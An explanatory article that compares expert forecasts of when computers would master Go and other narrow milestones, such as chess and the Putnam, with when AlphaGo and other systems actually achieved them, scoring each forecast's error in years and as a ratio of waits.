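# Expert forecasts of Go and other narrow AI milestones compared with when they arrived

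## Go, AlphaGo and how a forecast is compared with an arrival date

Artificial intelligence researchers have often forecast when machines would reach narrow milestones, which are specified achievements at one task, such as beating the best Go players, folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant, or matching the top entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for university students. Many of the forecast dates have now passed and a good number of the achievements have happened, so the forecasts can be compared with the actual dates. The best-known case is the board game Go, which programs played badly for decades and at which many specialists expected professionals to stay ahead for another ten years or so. Between October 2015 and May 2017, a program called AlphaGo beat first a professional, then one of the greatest players alive, and finally the top-ranked player in the world.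 The comparison is difficult because a forecast about "mastering Go" could have meant any of those wins.

### The game

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and each player tries to fence off more territory than the other. The rules are short, but the number of possible games makes Go hard for computers. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Those figures imply roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^123 in chess. No computer can search all the sequences in either game, so a chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores the position it has reached.

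A chess program can score a position fairly easily by adding up the values of the pieces and adjusting for where they stand. This method doesn't work in Go. As Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explained, a single stone is worth little by itself, and the value of a position depends on which stones will eventually live and which the opponent will capture, which can stay unsettled for much of a long game. From about 2006, programmers used Monte Carlo tree search to get around this problem. The program plays a position out to the end many times with more or less random moves, counts how often it wins, and then tries the more successful moves more often. If random play wins 73 percent of the time after one move and 54 percent after another, the first move is probably better, and the program needs hardly any knowledge of Go to work this out.

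Go players measure strength in grades. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, then climb through the amateur dan grades to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9. On KGS, an online Go server, a player one amateur dan stronger than the opponent wins roughly 79 percent of the time. When the players are unequal, the weaker one can take handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. The number of stones a program needs to beat a professional is therefore a rough measure of how far it is from professional strength.

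### From four stones to none

The handicap that programs needed against strong players fell quickly once they used Monte Carlo tree search. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, very strong players in 1998 could give a program 25 to 30 stones and still win. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional with nine stones. Zen beat the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki with four in March 2012, Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida with four in March 2013, and Zen won a game with three that June. In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues still cited a four-stone win as the level of the best programs. These were exhibition games, and the association doubts that the professionals always took them seriously, so the gap may have been wider than the handicaps indicate.

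Games without a handicap support the same conclusion. In 2014 Crazy Stone lost a match to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur and many-time German champion, but won a game. Zen lost to Dickhut 3–1 in October 2015.

That same month, from 5 to 9 October 2015, DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought in 2014, played its program AlphaGo against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion. AlphaGo won the five formal games 5–0. It also won the faster informal games, but only 3–2. DeepMind kept the result private until 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced it in *AlphaGo*.

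AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network, first trained on about 30 million positions from human games, picks out promising moves so that the search has fewer branches to follow. A value network, trained on games the program played against itself, estimates who is winning so that the search can stop sooner. The program averaged that estimate with the result of a quick playout. A version that ran on many machines was far stronger than any earlier Go program.

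AlphaGo's public test was a match against Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, which it won 4–1. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes Lee as one of the very top professionals of the time. Around New Year 2017, an improved version played professionals online under a false name and won all 60 games, though at fast time limits. AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, in a match that ended on 27 May 2017. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) called Ke the world number one and announced the program's retirement from competition.

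### Which of these was "mastering Go"?

DeepMind's own accounts differ on which event experts had thought was a decade away. In their 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that beating a professional without handicap had been "previously thought to be at least a decade away", referring to the match against Fan Hui. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) wrote instead that AlphaGo had defeated a world champion, Lee Sedol, "a decade before many experts thought possible". The difference matters little here because the two matches were only five months apart. A forecast of about ten years, like the one Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, made in 2014, misses both by a wide margin. But Lee was much stronger than Fan, a 2-dan professional, and if progress had been slower, the two events could have been years apart.

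Being reliably better than every human is an even stronger condition, and harder to date. Lee won a game against AlphaGo in 2016, and Ke was ranked above him as the top player. The match against Ke was only three games. AlphaGo won the first by half a point, but this is weak evidence that the two were close in strength, because AlphaGo was trained to win regardless of the margin.

Katja Grace, who also led the 2016 survey discussed below, argued for 2017 in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). She pointed to a newer version that DeepMind revealed that October, which beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Under the usual rating model, the new version's odds against Ke are its odds against the May version, 89 to 11, multiplied by the May version's odds against Ke. The new version was therefore better than Ke if the May version could win more than 11 percent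 of its games against him. The May version won all three of its games against him, which a player with an 11 percent chance per game would do about once in 750 tries. This calculation relies on strength against one opponent carrying over to another, which is not always true of real players, but the margin is wide enough that 2017 looks safe.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, by then the top-ranked human, beat KataGo, one of the strongest current programs, by two games to one after receiving two handicap stones. Thirteen years earlier, the program had been the side that received handicap stones. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin's two stones amounted to an opening lead of 18.5 points and a 99 percent chance of winning, but people in the Go world had still thought that a single win would be a success.

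### Two ways to measure the error

From here on, "arrival date" means the date of the first public demonstration that meets a milestone as worded. For beating a professional at Go, that is 27 January 2016, when AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui became public, rather than October 2015, when they were played.

A hypothetical forecaster says on 1 January 2015 that a computer will master Go in two years, by 1 January 2017. The first measure of accuracy is the error in years, which is the arrival date minus the predicted date. It is negative if the milestone arrived earlier than predicted. The second measure is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, both counted from the day of the forecast. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and 0.5 means the milestone took half as long as predicted.

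| Event taken as "mastering Go" | Arrival date | Error in years | Actual wait ÷ forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a professional without handicap (Fan Hui) | 27 January 2016 | −0.9 | 0.53 |
| Beating a top player (Lee Sedol) | 15 March 2016 | −0.8 | 0.60 |
| Being reliably better than every human (Ke Jie) | 27 May 2017 | +0.4 | 1.20 |

The same predicted date was therefore either most of a year too late or five months too early, depending only on the meaning of "master". The result also depends on whether public or private dates are used. Counting the Fan Hui match from its last day, 9 October 2015, would change the first row to −1.2 years and 0.38.

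The error in years is the more natural of the two measures, but it is lopsided. A two-year forecast can be too cautious by at most two years, because nothing arrives before the forecast is made, whereas it can be too bold by any amount. A five-month miss also counts the same whether the forecast looked two years ahead or 34. The ratio separates these cases, since five months is 20 percent of a two-year wait and about 1 percent of a 34-year wait. However, ratios are unstable when the forecast wait is short, because a few months' delay can double them. For a milestone that nobody has reached yet, both measures give only a minimum, which grows with time.

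### Early, late and open

The largest single set of forecasts comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports a survey answered by 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. For each of 32 narrow milestones, Grace and colleagues asked a random subset of at least 24 respondents how likely it was to be feasible by various dates. They then fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves for each milestone. The pooled median is the number of years at which the average curve reaches 50 percent. Adding that number to mid-2016 gives the forecast date.

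A survey item is early if a public demonstration met it before its pooled median date. It is late if that date passed without one, even if somebody met it afterwards. It is open if nobody has met it and the date is still ahead. The item's wording decides what counts, and it can be strict. "Mastering Go" can mean several things, and the survey's own Go question, with a pooled median of 17.6 years, requires beating the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. Grace and colleagues put Lee's lifetime total at perhaps 50,000 games and AlphaGo's games against itself at perhaps a hundred million, so none of AlphaGo's victories meets that item.

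This rule can be unfair to the forecasters because it dates a milestone from when someone first achieves it in public. The respondents were estimating when a task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Labs may leave dull or expensive tasks alone for years after they could have done them, so a milestone can arrive later than forecast even if the respondents were right about when it became feasible.

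The other distortion is that a long forecast can be shown to be too pessimistic decades before it can be shown to be too optimistic. The pooled median forecast for matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition was 33.8 years, or about 2050. If a machine does this in the 2020s, the milestone immediately counts as early. If the respondents were far too optimistic, the milestone cannot count as late until 2050 and remains open until then.

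The effect on a simple tally is considerable. By December 2026 the pooled median dates of 21 of the 32 items had passed, and 11 were still to come. Suppose the respondents had been perfectly calibrated, so that each item had an even chance of arriving before its median date. Ten or eleven of the 21 should then be early and about as many late. Some of the other 11 would also have arrived by now and would count as early, but none of them could count as late yet. If four had arrived, the tally would be 14 or 15 early against 10 or 11 late, and the respondents would look too cautious despite having made no systematic error.

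Counting only the 21 items whose forecast dates have passed removes this bias. It also excludes some of the most interesting cases, because a milestone forecast for 2050 that arrives in the 2020s is a miss of 20 years or more, while a five-year forecast can be too cautious by at most five years. The long-range items therefore need a separate analysis that shows the size of each miss, and they should not count toward any percentage of forecasts that came early.

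## What individual experts predicted for Go before 2016

Most experts who predicted before 2016 when a computer would beat strong Go players did so in passing, to a journalist or in a line of a book. They rarely gave a probability, and they did not all predict the same event. Six of their predictions include a year or a number of years, ranging from five years to a century, and can be compared with AlphaGo's results.

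### A hundred years and ten years

The longest forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, Hut told a New York Times writer that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. The writer contacted him again for a 2016 article, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, and Hut replied that he had been "way off, clearly".

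Hut did not say which humans the computer had to beat. If he meant players like Lee Sedol, the actual wait was 18.7 years, counting from the middle of 1997. He forecast 100 years, so the error is −81.3 years and the ratio of actual to forecast wait is 0.19. If he meant every human, the match against Ke Jie is the better test, and the figures become −80.1 years and 0.20. Hut also allowed for more than a hundred years, so these are the smallest errors consistent with his forecast.

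His remark about beginners was fair at the time, when strong players could give a program 25 stones and still win. But the programs' weakness was little indication of how fast they would improve, and Monte Carlo tree search did not appear until nine years later.

Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone was one of the strongest Go programs in the world, and in 2014 it beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. Wired asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. He was reluctant to predict. According to BuzzFeed News' *Google Beats Facebook In The Race To Defeat The Ancient Game Go*, he guessed "maybe ten years".

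Coulom's guess, made in May 2014, implied a date of May 2024. AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui became public on 27 January 2016, after only 1.7 years, which gives an error of −8.3 years and a ratio of 0.17. Coulom may have been thinking of a player of Yoda's class, much stronger than Fan. In that case the match against Lee is the right test, but the wait is still only 1.8 years, the error −8.2 years and the ratio 0.18.

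Hut missed by about ten times as many years as Coulom, but their errors were about equal in proportion, since the event took less than a fifth of the time each had allowed. Coulom's miss is more surprising because he was writing one of the best programs himself, it already needed only a four-stone handicap, and the event was less than two years away.

### Forecasts of world-champion play

David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion who had spent most of his life around game-playing programs, had a good record of forecasting chess but was far too cautious about Go. In *The Games Computers Play*, written for HuffPost UK the month before the match against Lee, Levy recalled his correct prediction that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. Since then he had told "anyone who would listen" that programs would not reach world-champion level until about 2035.

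Levy thought progress would be slow because programmers could not get the knowledge they needed from strong Go players, who often cannot explain why a move is good. They say that one side has "better shape", and a programmer can't do much with that. His argument assumes that a person has to put the knowledge into the program by hand, but AlphaGo's networks learned it from records of games. The Fan Hui result alone was enough for Levy to concede that he had been wrong.

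His error is about −19 years whenever he is taken to have made the forecast, but the ratio changes a great deal. Counting from mid-1994, he allowed 41 years for something that took 21.7, a ratio of 0.53. Counting from January 2015, he allowed 20.5 years for something that took 1.2, a ratio of 0.06. The original forecast was therefore off by a factor of about two, which is not bad for one that looked four decades ahead. The larger mistake was to go on repeating the same year while programs went from needing 25 stones to needing four. (All this depends on Levy's own memory of what he used to say.)

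The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a shorter estimate in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that programs had been improving by about one dan a year and that, if this continued, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo improved much faster than one dan a year. Bostrom's estimate may have been right for the rate he assumed, but it was as far off as Coulom's guess.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had helped build Deep Blue, made a much better forecast seven years earlier. In *Cracking Go*, published in IEEE Spectrum in October 2007, he wrote that a world-champion-level Go machine could be built within ten years. At the time the best programs could not beat good amateurs. AlphaGo beat Lee 8.5 years after the article appeared and Ke after 9.7 years, both within his ten-year limit.

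Hsu expected the machine to work by brute force, as Deep Blue had. He calculated that discarding bad lines early would let a machine as fast as Deep Blue search 12 moves ahead even in Go. Scoring the positions at the end of those lines was the harder problem, and he thought each one might require searching up to a million more positions. That would take a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. A single modern chip could be 100 times as fast, combining 480 such chips would give another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in chipmaking would give a third factor of 100.

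AlphaGo met Hsu's date using a different method. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, noted in its *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AlphaGo examined orders of magnitude fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Its networks learned to judge positions, which Hsu had hoped to replace with search. Hsu was therefore right about the date but wrong about most of the mechanism, so his forecast is weaker evidence of foresight than the accuracy of its date would suggest. He was right that much more computing power would help. The largest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested before 2016 ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Hsu also had a reason to sound hopeful, since he was organising a student project at Microsoft Research Asia to test his ideas.

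The shortest forecast came from Michael Bowling, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker. At a conference in early 2015, Miles Brundage, who studied AI progress, asked him how long it would be before a program played Go better than any human. Bowling said five years at most, which proved correct with more than two years to spare. However, Brundage only reported the exchange in 2016, while arguing that AlphaGo's win was less surprising than people said. His recollection is weaker evidence than a forecast Bowling had published beforehand would be.

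Two other Alberta researchers, Jonathan Schaeffer and Martin Müller, gave no date. In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that progress had slowed over the previous few years but that programs would "eventually" play as well as human grand masters. Without a date, this forecast can't be judged early or late, and readers can't tell from it how soon the forecasters expected this to happen. Müller evidently didn't expect it soon. When AlphaGo's win became public, he said that if someone had asked him about it a week before, he would have answered "no way".

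The table lists the seven statements. For statements about beating the best players, the first figure is for the match against Lee and the second is for the match against Ke.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event named | Forecast year | Actual date | Error in years | Actual wait ÷ forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | From about 1994 | World-champion level | About 2035 | March 2016 / May 2017 | −19 / −18 | For Lee: 0.53 from mid-1994, 0.06 from January 2015 |
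| Hut | 1997 | A computer beats humans | 2097 or later | March 2016 / May 2017 | −81.3 / −80.1 | 0.19 / 0.20 |
| Hsu | October 2007 | World-champion-level machine can be built | 2017 at the latest | March 2016 / May 2017 | −1.5 / −0.3 | 0.85 / 0.97 |
| Coulom | May 2014 | Win without a handicap | 2024 | January 2016 | −8.3 | 0.17 |
| Bostrom | Mid-2014 | Beating the world champion, at one dan a year | About 2024 | March 2016 / May 2017 | −8.3 / −7.1 | 0.17 / 0.29 |
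| Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto | July 2014 | Matching human grand masters | None | March 2016 / May 2017 | None | None |
| Bowling | Early 2015 | Better than any human | 2020 at the latest | May 2017 | −2.7 | 0.46 |

All the errors in the table are negative, meaning that nobody named a date that passed without a strong program. This may only reflect which remarks people looked up after AlphaGo won. Not all the errors count as mistakes, because Hsu and Bowling gave outer limits, and their figures only show how much time was left. The other four forecasters who gave dates were much too pessimistic.

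### "At least a decade away"

Silver and colleagues were describing expert opinion when they claimed that an even-game win over a professional had seemed at least a decade away, but no careful poll of experts on Go seems to have existed at the time. Among the dated forecasts, only Coulom's was about winning an even game rather than world-champion play. He had said "maybe ten years", which is a central guess, while "at least a decade" is a minimum.

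Two officials of the British Go Association described similar expectations, although only after they knew the result. Toby Manning, who refereed the match against Fan Hui, said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that players had felt computers would take "another 10 years or so" to reach professional level. Diamond had expected computers to take at least five to ten years to beat the top players, which is harder. The paper's claim was therefore a fair account of what some well-placed people thought, though it was at the pessimistic end of what they said about beating an ordinary professional.

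Journalists then presented the estimate as a more widely held view. Business Insider's *A Google AI program just beat a human champion* first attributed it to the paper, then later described it as the view of "most experts in the field". Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that "many" had predicted it would take at least ten more years. Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, wrote that most AI researchers had expected it to take close to a decade for a program to beat some of the best players in the world, which AlphaGo had not yet done.

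The headline of MIT Technology Review's *Google’s AI Masters the Game of Go a Decade Earlier Than Expected* put the achievement ten years ahead of expectations, but the article reported that only a couple of years before, most Go players and programmers had believed it would take "several decades" for a program to master the game.

### Had anyone asked the experts?

Shortly after the announcement, Brundage objected to claims that experts had expected a long wait. He argued that these claims rested on selected quotations, and he knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts thought about the future of computer Go. Opinions had also differed. Brundage and others had said publicly, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. Bowling had predicted five years. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength and predicted a date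 of about 2015.

Selection could produce the familiar picture of experts who thought Go was far off. If only ten of 50 experts had expected to wait a decade or more, those ten could still supply every quotation in articles about AlphaGo, and a journalist writing about a surprising result has good reason to call them first. A forecast of a hundred years is also much more entertaining to repeat than one that was about right. Hut was not a computer Go researcher, yet the New York Times writer returned to his remark in 2016 and called it the prevailing wisdom of its time.

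Still, the result surprised people who knew the field well. Coulom had written one of the leading programs, Müller had helped write Fuego, another strong program, and Levy had followed the field for decades. David Fotland, who had also written a Go program, called the leap in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's report on the match. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, told Conn that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Brundage accepted that some experts were surprised and that Coulom was no amateur, but argued that a few such people do not make a consensus.

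Surprise is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an expert in January 2016 gave a computer an even chance of beating a professional within five years, with the same chance every week, the probability for any one week would be about 0.3 percent. Asked the week before the announcement whether it was about to happen, that expert could reasonably have said "no way", as Müller did, while holding a view close to Bowling's. Only Coulom, Diamond and Manning mentioned a figure of around ten years when expressing surprise, and two of the three did so afterwards.

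The pessimists may also have been assuming that small teams would keep building Go programs. A typical Go program before AlphaGo was the work of one or two people with modest hardware, and ten years might have been a sensible estimate for Coulom working more or less alone. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the problem and used Google's computers. Levy said he was wrong because he had not allowed for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, deciding to take on Go. Brundage also reported that game AI specialists had met a year or so before the announcement and generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress.

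That defence is only partly convincing. By January 2016 a very small team at Facebook had used neural networks to raise its program by two or three dan in a few months, to a solid amateur 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS server. Neither was close to beating a top professional. But small teams were improving their programs so quickly with neural networks that the milestone probably wouldn't have taken another eight years, even if DeepMind had never tried. A forecaster also has to allow for someone with a lot of money becoming interested. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, four months before Coulom gave his estimate, though few people could have known then that Go would be a target.

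### Six weeks before the match against Lee

After the Fan Hui result came out, the question for experts narrowed to whether AlphaGo would beat Lee in March. They could now study the records of five formal games, and many still expected Lee to win.

Schaeffer said he would bet on Lee. He was thinking of chess, where Deep Blue had started to beat grandmasters regularly in 1989 but needed another eight years to beat Kasparov. He thought AlphaGo might make the same progress faster, perhaps "within a year or two". Fotland also expected Lee to win. In the British Go Association release, Jaeho Yang of the Korean Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go) thought the program might win one or two games but not the match. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary general of the International Go Federation, doubted in the release that AlphaGo was strong enough for the world's top professionals,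 but the same day in Scientific American she gave each side a 50 percent chance.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell was more careful. He told Conn that Lee was considerably stronger than Fan, but also that Fan had lost all five formal games to AlphaGo. Those losses did not show how much stronger AlphaGo was than Fan, so Russell would not confidently predict that humans would stay ahead much longer.

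In *Human vs Machine*, published in CNRS News in the week of the match, Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud came closest to identifying what the outsiders were missing. In Lee's favour, they wrote that Fan ranked only around 600th or 700th in the world, and that experts who had gone through the games thought he had been ahead for much of the match, so a player like Lee would have won comfortably. DeepMind's engineers agreed that the October version of AlphaGo would have lost to Lee, but they said that the current version was much stronger, and only they could test it. Cauwet and Teytaud concluded that the engineers' optimistic prediction "could thus prove reliable".

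They gave no probability, so there is little to score. They were right, though, that the October games no longer showed how strong the program was. AlphaGo went from its first win against a professional to its win over Lee in five months, while Deep Blue had taken eight years to get from beating grandmasters to beating the world champion.

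## Bets, trend lines and crowd forecasts in chess, Go and Atari

The remarks about Go that journalists collected after AlphaGo's win were mostly too pessimistic. Bets, trend lines and crowd forecasts don't have the same bias. Some predicted a milestone too early, and a few were very close. They are also easier to judge, because a bet needs agreed terms and a forecasting site has to rule on the outcome.

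### Chess

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules kept computers out. Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until May 1997. The wait was therefore 39.5 years instead of ten, an error of +29.5 years and a ratio of 3.95. (Deep Blue won a match and never held the title, so on a literal reading even 1997 is too generous to Simon.)

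David Levy, who later expected Go programs to need until 2035, was far more accurate about chess. In 1968 he bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie £500 that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. He recalled in HuffPost UK that the stake was more than half a year's salary. He won that bet and a later one with the computer expert Dan McCracken, which covered another five years.

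If the stakes were even, betting against Levy made sense only for someone who thought a computer had a better than even chance of beating him by 1978. McCarthy and Michie presumably thought so, but the win they expected within ten years took more than 15. Bets are a crude record of opinion, though, because they show which side of 50 percent a person is on but not how far, and some people will bet on their own field out of loyalty.

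After the second bet, Levy wrote an article predicting that a program would first win a match against a reigning world champion in 1997. The prediction was correct, and he made it about a decade in advance.

Unlike Simon, Levy had a long record of how strong chess programs were. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, fairly smoothly for most of that time. (A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent scores about three points out of four.) At that rate, a program 550 points below the champion would catch up in 11 years. In 1957 Simon had hardly any record to extend, so he was guessing both the rate of improvement and the distance to the champion.

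### The bet between Cook and Tromp

In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer who studied computer Go, asked programmers and other enthusiasts when a program would reach amateur 1-dan and when one would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a researcher who was then a Dutch 1-kyu player, found the answers optimistic. According to computer-go.info, he wondered whether people would bet $1,000 on them. He said he would happily bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

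The optimists may have overrated the programs of the day. The same site rates the strongest programs of 1997 at around 1-kyu, one grade below 1-dan. But at the end of that year the leading program, Handtalk, needed 11 handicap stones to beat two of three Taiwanese trainee professionals. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts the trainees as amateur 6-dans, so the result is worth about 6-kyu. In 2003 another program, Go++, beat a 5-kyu amateur with nine handicap stones, the number a 14-kyu player would take. Grace estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year over three decades. At that rate, a 1-kyu program would reach 1-dan in one year and a 6-kyu program in six, so overrating the programs could by itself have made the forecasts several years too early.

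Cook and Tromp settled the bet in London at the end of December 2010. The original terms allowed any hardware that Cook could bring to the site, and the two later agreed that he could use a remote computer after the first two games. Zen was probably the strongest program, but its developer would not let it play, so Cook used David Fotland's Many Faces of Go. Tromp won 4–0. In a forum poll beforehand, *The Shodan Go Bet*, 22 of the 36 voters had backed Tromp and seven had backed the computer.

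Tromp agreed to a rerun against Zen in January 2012, this time over the internet. American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) gave Zen's rank on the KGS server as 4 to 5 dan. Zen won 3–1, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012).

Cook therefore lost his money by about a year, on a bet that ran for more than 13 years. Anyone in his survey who had named a date well before 2011 was further off. But the bet was harder for the computer than the survey question, because Tromp improved to European 2-dan while the programs were catching up with him. Cook might also have won with a different program, since he judged in a comment on Polldaddy that Zen was strong enough to give Tromp "a run for his money". A program good enough to win may have existed in 2010, in which case the optimists were nearly right about what programs could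 do by then, even though nobody demonstrated it in time.

In August 1997, Finney (1997) told a mailing list in *Re: Computers and games* that players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave about a 60 percent chance that a computer would be Go champion before 2020. Finney took this to mean that they didn't expect it soon. If the chance was the same every year, 60 percent by 2020 implies an even chance by about the middle of 2014. If the chance rose over time, that date would be somewhat later. Either way, the date is close to those of AlphaGo's wins over Lee and Ke. Piet Hut made his forecast of a hundred years in the same summer of 1997.

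### Extending the line

A trend forecast takes a measure of strength and divides the distance left to a goal by the rate of improvement. For example, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, Zen's rank on KGS was 1-dan in 2009, 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012, a gain of about 1.3 grades a year. Players in *Provocative Question*, a forum thread that Althofer started in March 2012, treated 9-dan on KGS as a rough marker of professional strength. At 1.3 grades a year, Zen would gain the remaining four grades in three years and reach 9-dan in 2015. Beating the best players in the world would take somewhat longer.

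In 2011, Yamashita extrapolated that Go programs would pass the best humans in four years. Counting from the middle of 2011, his date was about nine months before the match against Lee and almost two years before the match against Ke. Of the forecasters of world-class Go discussed so far, only Yamashita gave a date that was too early.

| Forecast | Made | Forecast date | Actual date | Error in years | Actual wait ÷ forecast wait |
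|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: computer chess champion | November 1957 | November 1967 | May 1997 | +29.5 | 3.95 |
| McCarthy and Michie: computer beats Levy | 1968 | 1978 | After 1983 | More than +5 | More than 1.5 |
| Levy: program beats the chess champion | Mid-1980s | 1997 | May 1997 | 0 | 1 |
| Cook: program beats Tromp | 1997 | End of 2010 | January 2012 | +1.0 | 1.08 |
| Yamashita: Go programs pass the best humans | 2011 | 2015 | March 2016 / May 2017 | +0.7 / +1.9 | 1.2 / 1.5 |

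None of the errors is negative, whereas every error among the individual Go forecasts was. The table treats the people who took the bets as if they expected to win exactly at the deadline. Five cases are too few to support broad conclusions, but they show that people who knew the field weren't always too cautious.

Yamashita's result also depends partly on the year in which he drew his line, because progress was fast in 2011 and slowed soon after. In the middle of 2011, 19 of 30 voters in the forum poll *Computers reach 5d on KGS* expected a steady 6-dan program within a year, and Zen had reached 6-dan by March 2012, at least in fast games. In April 2012, 22 of 27 voters in the next poll, *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, expected a program to hold 7-dan within two years. Almost four years later, Zen had reached 7-dan only briefly, and in February 2016 it was still taking a four-stone handicap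 against a professional, as it had against Takemiya in March 2012.

Zen was at 5-dan in early 2012, and by the start of 2015 no program was yet steadily above 6-dan. At that rate of one grade in three years, the three grades left to 9-dan would have taken until 2024. The same method and measure had given 2015 three years earlier. Compared with the 2024 projection, the ten-year estimates that Coulom and Bostrom gave in 2014 look much less eccentric.

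Althofer wrote in 2012 that, one and two years earlier, several programmers had thought Monte Carlo tree search would soon reach a limit. He had believed them, but Zen's wins that month had left him unsure. Another player in his thread, posting as gowan, argued that solid professional strength would require a new approach, because nobody had yet found a good way to evaluate a position. AlphaGo's value network provided one four years later, so gowan's forecast was better than most of the forecasts that gave a date.

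### Why AlphaGo was ahead of the line

When AlphaGo's first win became public, Miles Brundage argued that much of the jump in playing strength came from DeepMind's resources. DeepMind had a larger team, a cluster of processors and a large collection of human games from KGS. In DeepMind's tests, hardware alone could raise AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, roughly the distance from amateur to professional. A player 800 points stronger wins about 99 games in 100.

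Brundage also thought the timing depended on hardware. The same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman program ten or 20 years earlier. If DeepMind had started ten or 20 years later, the same project might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in a single step.

However, the cluster explains less of AlphaGo's lead than its size suggests. In their 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues also tested a version that ran on one machine, with 48 processors and eight graphics chips. It won 494 of 495 even games against earlier programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone, and it won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four stones. The cluster version beat the single-machine version in 77 percent of games, an advantage of about one amateur grade on KGS, but the single-machine version was already more than four stones ahead of its rivals. Most of the 800 points came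 from moving from a very small machine to one with enough hardware to search properly.

The human games mattered less in the long run than Brundage allowed for. He wrote that nobody could know how much AlphaGo depended on them until DeepMind trained a version only by having it play against itself. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which, according to the British Go Association, started with only the rules and became stronger than the original in 40 days. So DeepMind did not need a large collection of human games, although having one may well have let it succeed in 2015 instead of a year or two later.

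That leaves the team and its ideas, which are hard to separate. A larger group can try more designs, and David Silver and Aja Huang, who led the work, knew both Go and computer Go very well. Brundage wanted to compare AlphaGo with Facebook's program on equal hardware, but Facebook's program was offline by then. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much of DeepMind's gain of four or more stones came from better ideas and how much came from having 15 people to work on them.

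Extending a line through past results assumes that the number of people working on a problem stays roughly stable over short periods, as Grace stated in her 2013 report. A line through Zen's ranks therefore forecasts only what small teams would achieve, and doesn't show how much time a rich company would save. A lead of more than four stones equaled more than four years of progress at Grace's long-run rate of one stone a year, and more than 12 years at the slower pace after 2012.

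Brundage admitted that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the reported trend, but he was not sure that it departed from a trend properly adjusted for effort. This is hard to test because nobody had published such a trend beforehand, and an adjustment chosen after the result can make almost any jump look expected. Adjusting for effort also doesn't explain why Google invested when it did. More practically, Brundage suggested that forecasters publish ranges for different levels of effort, data and hardware, which people could then check.

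### What the crowds gave AlphaGo

Metaculus, a site that combines predictions from anyone, opened a question on 22 December 2015 about whether an AI would beat a professional Go player in 2016. This was just before AlphaGo's first win, over Fan Hui, became public. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that the crowd put the chance at 30 percent before the news and 90 percent after it. The remaining doubt was partly over whether that match was official enough to count. When Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) closed, 131 people had answered and the forecast was still 90 percent.

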